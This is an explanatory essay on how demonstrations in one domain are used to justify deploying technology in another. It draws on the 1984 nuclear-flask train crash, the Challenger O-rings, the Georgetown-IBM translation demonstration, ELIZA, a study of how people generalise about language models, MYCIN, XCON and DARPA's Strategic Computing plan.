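# When a demonstration in one domain is used to justify deployment in another

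## What is being inferred when a demonstration is used to justify deployment?

People who build, sell or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems often justify using a system in one setting by pointing to what it did in another. For example, a program beats human champions at a quiz, and its maker offers it to hospitals. A language model passes a law exam, and lawyers begin to rely on it for court filings. In both cases, people infer from a success they have seen that the system will succeed in a setting where nobody has yet seen it do so. This kind of reasoning is much older than AI. Engineers have used it for rockets, aircraft fuel and nuclear containers, and sociologists who studied their arguments worked out several distinctions that are needed to analyze the AI cases.

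A demonstration shows, under arranged conditions, that a system can do something. A test is a trial with an uncertain outcome, designed to find out whether a claim is false. The source domain is the setting where people demonstrated or tested the system, and the target domain is the setting where they intend to use it. Transfer means that performance in the source domain holds, to a stated degree, in the target domain.

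Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. The system did X in the source domain.
2. The target domain is similar enough to the source domain.
3. So the system will do X in the target domain.

People usually say that a system did X in one setting and conclude that it will do X in another, without stating the premise that the two settings are alike. Often nobody disputes that the system did X, because there is film of it, or a score. The conclusion then depends on whether the settings are alike, and calling them alike means little until someone says in which respects. Two settings can differ in many ways that have no effect on X and in one way that prevents it.

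The missing premise appears in regulation. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reports that international rules on transporting radioactive material allow a designer to show that a container complies by referring to earlier demonstrations "of sufficiently similar nature". Whoever applies that clause has to decide how similar the earlier demonstrations must be.

### Two crashes in 1984

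The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. Some of the public did not trust the flasks. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, by Blythe, Hart and other engineers and consultants working for the Board, records complaints that the Board proved its designs only on scale models and that the official tests used impacts much slower than a real accident might cause.

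On 17 July 1984 the Board answered by sending an unmanned train into a full-size flask at 100 miles an hour, in front of 2,000 spectators in grandstands and a live television audience. The collision wrecked the locomotive, but the flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had wanted to "see you actually do it". He said that anyone still unconvinced was not going to be "convinced by anything". In their chapter *Crash!*, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch (2002) take him to have claimed that the crash had shown the flasks to be safe. The Board's booklet on the event, which appears in the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, was titled *The CEGB Proves its Point*.

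The engineers saw the train crash differently because they already knew roughly what would happen. They had spent about four years on more than a hundred trials of components, models and whole flasks, including quarter-scale train crashes. In March 1984 they had dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto a rigid target. The drop was much harsher than the crash, with a peak force of 75 meganewtons compared with 29. The blow to the flask in the crash was fairly mild partly because the locomotive absorbed energy as it crumpled into the wreckage that impressed viewers.

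This does not mean that the Board rigged the collision. Blythe and colleagues describe how the team turned the lid joint towards the locomotive, put a valve in the impact zone, lined up the tow-hook with the lid bolts and adjusted the engine to exceed its rated top speed. But it was still a single accident chosen by the Board. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* describes a specially made wagon lying on its side, its wheel assemblies already detached as if in a derailment. An expert disputing the conclusion could ask about other accidents. The Board's own survey of its routes found bridges far higher than nine metres, including one 50 metres above the ground. A crash in the open also provides little evidence about a long fire in a tunnel. Collins and Pinch discuss that case, along with the objections of the campaign group Greenpeace, in *The Golem at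 Large*, the book containing their chapter.

The Board answered some of these objections. Real ground gives way more than a rigid test target does, and the Board's analysts put the chance of a flask falling more than 20 metres onto rock at about one in a hundred million per year. But those answers came from the surveys and drop tests, and the film of the crash added almost nothing to them. By the definitions above, the crash was a demonstration. IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 millions of people tuned in* similarly concludes that more conventional tests could have supplied most of what was learned, and that the purpose was to show the public.

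Collins set this event beside an American one from the same year. When an aircraft's tanks burst in a crash, the kerosene can spray out as a fine mist that burns as a fireball. The British company ICI had developed an additive that made the fuel less prone to misting. On 1 December 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration and the space agency NASA crashed an empty, remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying this "anti-misting" kerosene onto a dry lake bed in California, where metal cutters had been set up to tear the wings open. The aircraft came down with one wing low and swung round, and a cutter went into an engine. A large fireball followed, and crews needed more than an hour to put the fire out.

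To television viewers, this looked like a clear failure. ICI's specialists disagreed. A steel blade cutting through a running engine is hardly typical of a crash landing, and they could also point to unburnt fuel in the wreck. The additive never came into general use.

The usual labels for the two events are almost the wrong way round. Many people called the train crash a test, but its organisers did not expect to learn from it whether flasks were safe. The aircraft crash was officially named the Controlled Impact Demonstration, yet its outcome was open, and informed people could argue over the result, as they often can after open trials. Viewers could not easily tell the two kinds of event apart, and in both cases they thought they had seen the answer for themselves.

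Collins's phrase "distance lends enchantment" describes part of this. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that researchers at the centre of a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep meeting their colleagues' counter-arguments. People one step further out become certain sooner because they hear a condensed version and often face a yes-or-no decision in which small doubts don't help. Once they have decided, the doubts at the centre become harder to maintain. This is a claim about how knowledge spreads, separate from any psychological habits observers have. It fits both crashes, and it suggests that the people who authorise a deployment will often be surer of the similarity premise than the people who ran the trial.

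### Projecting from a trial to use

Even a proper test requires an inference from trial to use. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, credit Pinch with the idea that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. Pinch also argued that a test result shows how a technology performed in the trial, whereas engineers want to know how it will perform in use. They have to project the result from one to the other, and that projection depends on a judgment that trial and use are similar in the ways that matter.

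His example was the space shuttle, whose booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. In 1977 engineers filled a booster casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The casing held, but the joint opened slightly under pressure when the designers had expected it to close, and this loosened the squeeze on the rings. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center were worried, but Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not think the result meant a serious problem in flight. Both sides had the same measurements but disagreed about how closely cold water in a casing on the ground resembled burning gas in a rocket.

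The question arose again in January 1986, on the night before the shuttle Challenger's last launch. Twenty-four shuttle missions had flown and returned, none of them with the joints colder than about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). The forecast was for freezing weather. Times Higher Education's *Wrenches in the high-tech toolbox* (1999) recounts that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly opposed the launch and his managers overruled him. A seal failed soon after lift-off, and seven astronauts died. The earlier flights could not establish whether a launch in freezing weather belonged in the same class as them, which required a separate judgment. Collins and Pinch connect the shuttle case to a problem they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so somebody has to decide which respects count.

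The argument also applies to sceptics. No trial is identical to use, so a critic can always find a difference, but must also give some reason to think that X depends on it. Donald MacKenzie, whose study of American long-range missile testing Marres and Stark discuss, concluded that logic and evidence alone do not explain why people accept most test results. In his account, disputes end because accredited practitioners share conventions about what counts as adequate testing. That seems right as a description, but it does not guarantee that they end in the right place.

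For scale models, the flask engineers tested the similarity itself instead of relying on convention. A full-size flask weighs 48 tonnes or more, so the Board normally proved its designs on small replicas. Theory showed that a replica cannot match the original in every respect. If a model of the same metal hits the ground at the same speed, the stresses match, but the metal in the smaller object deforms faster, and neither tearing nor gravity scales properly. The team therefore built the same shapes at several sizes and broke them. The faster deformation hardly mattered for solid, thick-walled flasks, but welded plate structures that buckled and tore departed markedly from the scaling rules. Tso and colleagues note that the small models underestimated how far the full-size ones would deform. Bolts with a drain hole down the middle also unexpectedly stretched less before they broke, and a model-maker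 might easily have left out the hole. The full-size drop then came out as the models had predicted. By that stage the engineers had divided "similar enough" into separate claims that trials could have shown to be false, and one of those claims did fail for one kind of structure.

### Five differences

Five kinds of difference between a source domain and a target domain cover most of the cases in the history of AI.

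| Difference | What changes | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | What the system has to deal with | A driver who learned on dry roads meets snow for the first time |
| Task | What the system has to do | A good home cook takes over a restaurant kitchen and must also order stock and time forty meals |
| People | Who operates the system, supervises it or depends on it | A recipe works for its author and fails for a reader who has never seen the dough |
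| Opponents | Whether anyone gains by making the system fail | A cheap bicycle lock lasts for years in a village and one night outside a city station |
| Cost of error | What a failure costs | Someone who happily walks along a kerb refuses a ledge of the same width on a roof |

Unlike the other factors, the harm an error causes changes how often failure is acceptable, even if the system fails no more often than before. A film recommender that is wrong one time in twenty is good, but a machine that sets drug doses with the same error rate is dangerous.

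All five apply to the flask. In service it might hit a bridge abutment instead of a locomotive (inputs), or have to survive a fire (task). Ordinary crews would routinely bolt down the lid without a project team checking every detail (people). An attacker might fire an armour-piercing weapon at it (opponents), and it would contain spent fuel (cost of error). A critic who raises any of these still has to show that it matters, but the list makes it harder to leave the second premise unstated.

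Statisticians and psychologists have names for parts of this problem. Distribution shift is a change between source and target in how often each kind of input occurs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. A vet who moves from a city practice to farming country sees more cows and fewer cats, which is the first kind of shift. The second kind is easier to miss. A bare tree is healthy in January and probably dying in July, so the same sight calls for different answers. Both kinds belong under "inputs" in the table.

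External validity is a wider concept, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, settings and times, so it covers most of the second premise. A drug trial that enrolled only young men may have little external validity for 80-year-old women, however carefully the doctors ran it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When it is poor, the first premise, that the demonstration showed the ability, is in doubt. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy room, the marks partly measure hearing, so they are not a good guide to how well the pupils would spell in an office, however similar the office is to the school.

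The inference can still be sound. People rely on it whenever they hire someone on the strength of a previous job, and they are often right to. It also held for the flasks, as far as the record then went. Blythe and colleagues count more than 7,000 rail journeys in over 20 years without an accident that released radioactivity. Developers can't always wait for evidence from the target domain, since much of it comes only with use. But it is harder to tell when the inference is sound for AI than it was for steel. The flask engineers knew from physics which properties to worry about before they built any models. Developers of a system that has learned its behaviour from data seldom have such a list, and researchers are still working out how far formal theory can supply one.

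## Why do observers expect skill shown in one place to hold in another?

Nobody can watch a system do everything it may later have to do, so people judge the rest from what they have seen. They have done this with other people all their lives. Someone who translates a page of Russian chemistry into good English can also read a Russian menu, and has everyday knowledge such as that potatoes are food. A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because human skills tend to occur together. People learn easier things on the way to harder ones, and use the same eyes, memory and common sense for all of them.

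The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that predictions about AI go wrong partly because people confuse performance with competence. Performance is what a system did on a particular task, and competence is the wider ability that an observer credits it with. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks says that people watch someone do one task and judge how well that person would do another. These judgments are usually good when they are about people. But a machine may perform the same task without having any of the related skills a person would have, and an observer who judges it as they would judge a person will assume that the source and target domains are alike.

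### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, journalists went to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian. An operator who knew no Russian entered sentences spelled in Roman letters, and the machine printed English within seconds. The story made the front page of the New York Times. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the project with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules.

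Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how a system with just 250 dictionary entries and six rules worked. Each entry was a Russian word, stem or ending, with at most two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The machine used a code to look for another code on a nearby entry, and then picked one of the two equivalents or changed the word order. For instance, it translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on the code on the word before it. Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "law" the code for "constitutes", so the machine used "appears" in a sentence about Vladimir coming to work late in the morning.

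This isn't a rule of Russian, which ordinarily uses the same verb to say that someone is the director of something. If Garvin had added "director" to the dictionary, the code on Vladimir's name would still have made the machine write that Vladimir "appears" the director.

Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal". None was a question or contained a negative. Hutchins rejects the charge of fraud because the program really ran and could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. But about a dozen sentences on general subjects depended on codes that Garvin had devised for the occasion. Newspapers mostly quoted those because readers could judge them more easily, so the public saw the least representative part of the output.

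The reporters all stressed that the system had only 250 words and six rules, and Dostert himself called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But they treated the system as if it only needed more words and rules. The New York Times saw no foreseeable limit to the number of words a machine could store. Dostert said that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and that machines might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three" years. This would have been a fair guess if a person had translated those sixty sentences, because that person would mainly need more vocabulary.

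A simple way to check a translation system is to try it on a text of one's own. At a 1961 conference in England, a group whose leader had recently left Georgetown showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda but refused every request to try the system on anything else.

Hutchins thinks Dostert probably cared most about attracting research money, and the demonstration did attract it. The Central Intelligence Agency sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and later nearly $1.5 million more. The enlarged team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. Other groups started work in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union.

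The American agencies that paid for the research were disappointed with the results and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. ALPAC (1966) counted $19.8 million of government spending and found no machine translation of general scientific text, with "none" in "immediate prospect". When the Georgetown team tried to produce something useful in 1962, it needed people to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test with physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. A system that was essentially Georgetown's translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and left many words in Russian.

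ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences below this sample, remarked that the older output was more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee judged systems that had to handle real articles against a demonstration built for a small range of sentences. He is right that the comparison gives little evidence about whether the technology had got worse, because the inputs had changed completely. His objection is a little unfair to ALPAC, though, since it did describe the early text as "simple, or selected".

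### The first-step objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 became the first person with a paid post in machine translation research, had turned against the field's main goal well before ALPAC. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar-Hillel (1959) called it unreasonable to aim at high-quality translation without human help. An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, gives his best-known example, about a child looking for his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Readers understand that the pen is a playpen because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not work this out from any dictionary or grammar.

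Bar-Hillel also explained the early optimism. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and concluded that they were nearly finished, but those problems were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted this diagnosis and extended it to the rest of AI. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first step fallacy", a name he credited to Bar-Hillel.

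In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 a chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

The objection was right that the predicted dates were too early, but it has a mixed record on where first steps lead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and AI systems have since proved important new theorems. In translation, Macklovitch (1996) still sided with the sceptic in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, but today's language models translate scientific articles and easily handle Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen. Dostert's own comparison, the Wrights' first flight, was also a first step that led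 further, since people walked on the moon 66 years later.

The early demonstrations were better evidence of later success in chess than in machine translation. Dreyfus thought that chess programs would stall because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, whereas human players "zero in" on the promising part of the board. But Deep Blue won mostly by examining enormous numbers of positions, so the early programs were already using an approach that could eventually succeed. Machine translation became good only after researchers stopped writing rules by hand and built systems that learn from huge collections of text. The observers of 1954 were right that machines would translate, but the demonstration they saw gave them almost no reason to think so.

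Dreyfus asked whether AI's difficulties were the kind that grow gradually or whether researchers had reached a limit, like a climber at the top of a tree. Evidence can help answer this before the outcome is known. If a system keeps working about as well each time its builders enlarge it or give it unfamiliar cases, it is reasonable to expect the next enlargement to work too. The Georgetown team had no such run of results when Dostert made his forecast.

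Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating what machines cannot yet do as a permanent limit. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do.

Dreyfus and the optimists disagreed about forecasts, which can come true if someone later invents what is missing. A decision to deploy is about the system that already exists. Someone who relied on the 1954 program to read a Russian contract would not have benefited from good machine translation arriving in the twenty-first century.

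### ELIZA and automated therapy

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program looked for keywords in what the user typed. A keyword triggered one rule that took the sentence apart and another that built a reply from the pieces. When a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," the program swapped the pronouns and replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

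In its most famous script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who let the client take the lead. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Weizenbaum chose this style because he thought it would be the easiest kind of conversation to imitate. The style also hid the program's lack of knowledge. In Weizenbaum's example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking and never suspects that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users likewise assumed a purpose behind its replies, although the program had no knowledge of boats.

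Some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a potential treatment. Kenneth Colby, a friend of Weizenbaum's, had worked at a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. In 1966 he and two colleagues proposed computer therapy in a psychiatric journal. They estimated that one system could handle "several hundreds of patients an hour", in a passage that The Open University reproduces. They also wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use and that human therapists would stay involved.

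This shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked that users wanted to be alone with the program and that some people believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. He wrote in 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Nazzal, *Her Name Was ELIZA*). The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes fierce arguments over whether a machine should act as a therapist even where the alternative was no help.

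Weizenbaum was clearly right that ELIZA understood nothing, but patients might still have benefited from it. A clinical trial could have settled that question. The conversations that impressed people at MIT could not, because they were with curious visitors, whom a bad reply would not harm, rather than with patients on an understaffed ward.

### Measuring how people generalise

These episodes show people misjudging particular machines, but not how regular the habit is. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, set out to measure it. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and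 chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should not change their view of a model's arithmetic. When they generalised, they did so in regular ways. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey answers, predicted fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60.

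People often generalised wrongly. For example, the model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second, almost identically worded puzzle, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can give worse results. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. In real use, people choose what to ask, and they choose by what they think the model can do. Performance in use is then

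Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of all the questions people give to f that x makes up. A model with more right answers raises t, but it can also change h for the worse.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its users notice this and give it only arithmetic problems, so all its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its users see it solve multivariable problems, so they give it all three kinds. If they give it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

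To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. Their score rewarded confidence in right answers and, with a weight α, doubt about wrong ones. A user with this weighting should rely on the model only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). When α was 1, the threshold was 50 per cent and GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at 0.569. When α was 99, the threshold was 99 per cent and GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, while the small model Alpaca scored highest at 0.392.

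That reversal is real but slight, and it rests on predicted beliefs, since nobody in the study deployed a model. The low scores of all eight models are more striking. At the strictest setting, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would feel about questions the model gets wrong. Scores just under 0.4 mean people would have given the models roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions they in fact failed. The models date from 2023, and newer ones fail far fewer of these questions, though their abilities are still uneven. Vafa and colleagues also predict that people's expectations will change as they get to know the technology.

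The same habit can make people underrate a system. In the predictions drawn from the survey, a wrong answer changed people's beliefs about another question 46 per cent of the time, and a right answer only 32 per cent. People hardly changed their view of a model's chemistry when it got a basic question about colour right, but they were more likely to revise it when the model got the question wrong. That would be sensible with a human candidate, because an adult who fails at something so easy will probably fail at chemistry too, but a language model can make a silly mistake and still be good at chemistry. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux call this projecting human difficulty onto AI. In their experiments, people took failures on tasks that humans find easy as strong evidence about an AI system's overall ability, which could lead them to pass up a system worth using.

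A silly error shows that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well this particular system will do it. That is a reason to trust the system's successes on hard tasks less as well, and to test it on the task it would actually have to do.

Machine translation was also underrated for a time. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and left the public thinking that the whole idea was hopeless. The report itself was more cautious, judging only that quick success was very unlikely. It also printed a letter from the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, as it now is.

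## What did expert systems prove, and what were they then asked to do?

In the 1970s some AI researchers turned from general methods of reasoning to specialists' detailed knowledge. They built expert systems, programs that use what a specialist knows about one subject to give advice. A few of these programs did hard professional work well, and the evidence for this was much better than in the Georgetown or ELIZA episodes. In 1983 American defence planners cited such successes when they proposed intelligent machines for war. The dispute that followed was mostly about the second premise, because a battle differs in many ways from the work expert systems had done.

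### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's builders, describes the program's two parts. The knowledge base held facts and several kinds of medical rules. The inference engine was a general procedure for applying rules and contained no medical knowledge.

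Each rule had the form "if these things are true, conclude that there is evidence for this". The example below is simplified. It uses a clue to tuberculous meningitis that Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, mention:

> IF the patient has meningitis, and
> headache and other neurological symptoms began at least a week before admission,
> THEN there is some evidence that the cause is tuberculosis.

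MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal. To find the cause of an infection, it looked for rules whose THEN part named a cause, and checked whether their IF parts held. For the rule above, it had to establish that the patient had meningitis. If another rule could establish this from laboratory results, MYCIN tried that rule next. When no rule could supply a missing fact, it prompted the doctor for it. Other expert systems worked forwards, starting from the data and applying whatever rules fitted.

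Doctors could read MYCIN's rules, argue with them and change one without rewriting the program. MYCIN could also explain its advice by showing which rules it had used. But it could reach only conclusions that someone had provided for. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, it listed 120 possible organisms, but its rules tied only 25 of them directly to evidence.

### Ten cases of meningitis

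The team evaluated MYCIN three times, and *The Problem of Evaluation* openly describes what went wrong in the first two. In the first, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75 per cent of it. Critics objected that the evaluators were from Stanford, where MYCIN had been developed. Prescribing habits and the resistance of local bacteria vary between regions, so the specialists' approval might partly reflect Stanford's customs.

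For the second study, the team recruited five evaluators from Stanford and five from elsewhere, and the approval rate was again about 75 per cent. Nobody knew whether that was good, because no human specialist had gone through the same procedure for comparison. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it than with a colleague.

The third study, by Yu and colleagues, dealt with both problems. It concerned meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord that doctors often have to treat before a laboratory identifies the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The team ran MYCIN, unmodified, on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty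 specialists, a research fellow, a resident doctor and a medical student. They also recorded what the hospital had prescribed.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each patient. The prescriptions appeared in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, and either of the first two ratings counted as acceptance.

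| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
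| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Yu and colleagues sensibly claimed only that it "compares favorably" with the Stanford specialists, not that it beat them. The human scores also explain the earlier 75 per cent. Experts disagree so much about hard cases that even a very good prescriber will not get close to full approval.

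MYCIN's record on missed organisms is impressive too, because it covered them all without prescribing drugs indiscriminately. The hospital's doctors also missed none, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

This was a test by the definitions used here. The student's score shows that the method could tell good prescribing from bad, and MYCIN could have done badly. But it tested a limited ability, because somebody else had examined each patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. Treatment had also already been decided, so no patient's recovery depended on MYCIN's advice. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number and left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would do for patients, what it would cost and how the law would treat it.

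### Why MYCIN did not enter routine care

*The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps between designing an expert system and releasing it. A formal evaluation of its decisions is only the fourth. After that, the builders should find out whether users accept the system in their own setting, then run it there for an extended period. MYCIN never reached the fifth step. Its builders intended to test it on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that they never did and that they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. The meningitis results appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* the following year.

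In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) asked specialists whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors to run on their own small computers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, for example, and the program replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a new bacterium.

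Others told McCarthy that MYCIN was nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limits. When a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the diarrhoea long before then. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail to detect when a case falls outside it.

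He did not think this ruled out using MYCIN, since a doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. In his view, the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. MYCIN's results therefore depend partly on who is using it, and a good result with an attentive doctor is little evidence of how it would do with a hurried doctor or with no user at all.

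Nobody ran a trial to test whether MYCIN's skill with written summaries carried over to a ward, so MYCIN can't be counted as a case of failed transfer.

### XCON

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ordered its VAX-11 computers as collections of parts, and some orders left out essential parts or included incompatible ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production. DEC had failed several times to automate the job with ordinary software.

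John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for the task, called R1 at the university and XCON at DEC. It added or replaced parts until an order was complete and consistent, then drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components went. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

Stephen Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, that the program had about 750 rules in 1980 and could handle many orders but was not yet dependable. The DEC engineers who took it over mostly had no background in AI and needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. By the time Polit wrote, XCON had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 built in the United States. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000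 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON is good evidence that an expert system could do valuable work outside a laboratory, but it worked under favorable conditions. DEC used the program on the same kind of orders that McDermott had built it for. DEC also decided which parts to offer, so it could tell the maintainers about a new disk drive before any customer ordered one. Nobody gained by sending the program misleading orders, and a mistake meant that somebody had to reassemble a computer. Even so, DEC had to correct and extend the rules continually, and some of the rewriting was expensive.

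### The step to war

In October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted the money tied to applications that people outside computing could picture. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he reasoned that a "technology base" meant little to such people, who would ask what it would give a commander, and when.

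DARPA therefore offered something to each armed service. The army would get an autonomous vehicle that might, for instance, scout up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Air force pilots would get an "associate" that monitored the aircraft, took spoken commands and advised on tactics. The navy would get a battle management system that suggested what an enemy intended, generated possible responses, simulated their outcomes and wrote up the plan the commander chose.

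DARPA justified its confidence by writing that expert systems performing "as well as capable humans at situation analysis have already been demonstrated". It cited no study at that point. Elsewhere in the plan, it listed successful programs for diagnosing disease, evaluating geological sites, maintaining locomotives, analysing signals in electronic warfare and running air operations on a carrier. It then called expert systems "most appropriate" for command and control and high-level planning, and concluded that they would play a vital role in the military applications.

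Two of the programs on that list were military, so DARPA's evidence did not come only from hospitals and oil wells. DARPA also admitted that no existing system directly helped a commander to generate options or weigh uncertainty. But the list is weak evidence about battle management, because most of those programs interpreted data that no opponent was trying to falsify, and people could usually check the result before acting on it.

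MYCIN's builders had a clearer idea of which problems suited their method. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that it suits problems with a fixed list of possible answers and a bounded vocabulary. The user should be able to describe the problem with a single snapshot of data, and an expert should need some time to solve it, though not dozens of hours. A naval battle meets almost none of these conditions. The data keep changing, the enemy may do something that isn't on the list, and a commander may have only seconds to decide.

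DARPA recognized that war is unpredictable and made this its main argument for the program. The plan describes a radar in a recent conflict that could follow aircraft through ordinary manoeuvres. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar pointed at the middle of the group until it had lost all four aircraft, and programmers at home needed several days to write and deliver a fix.

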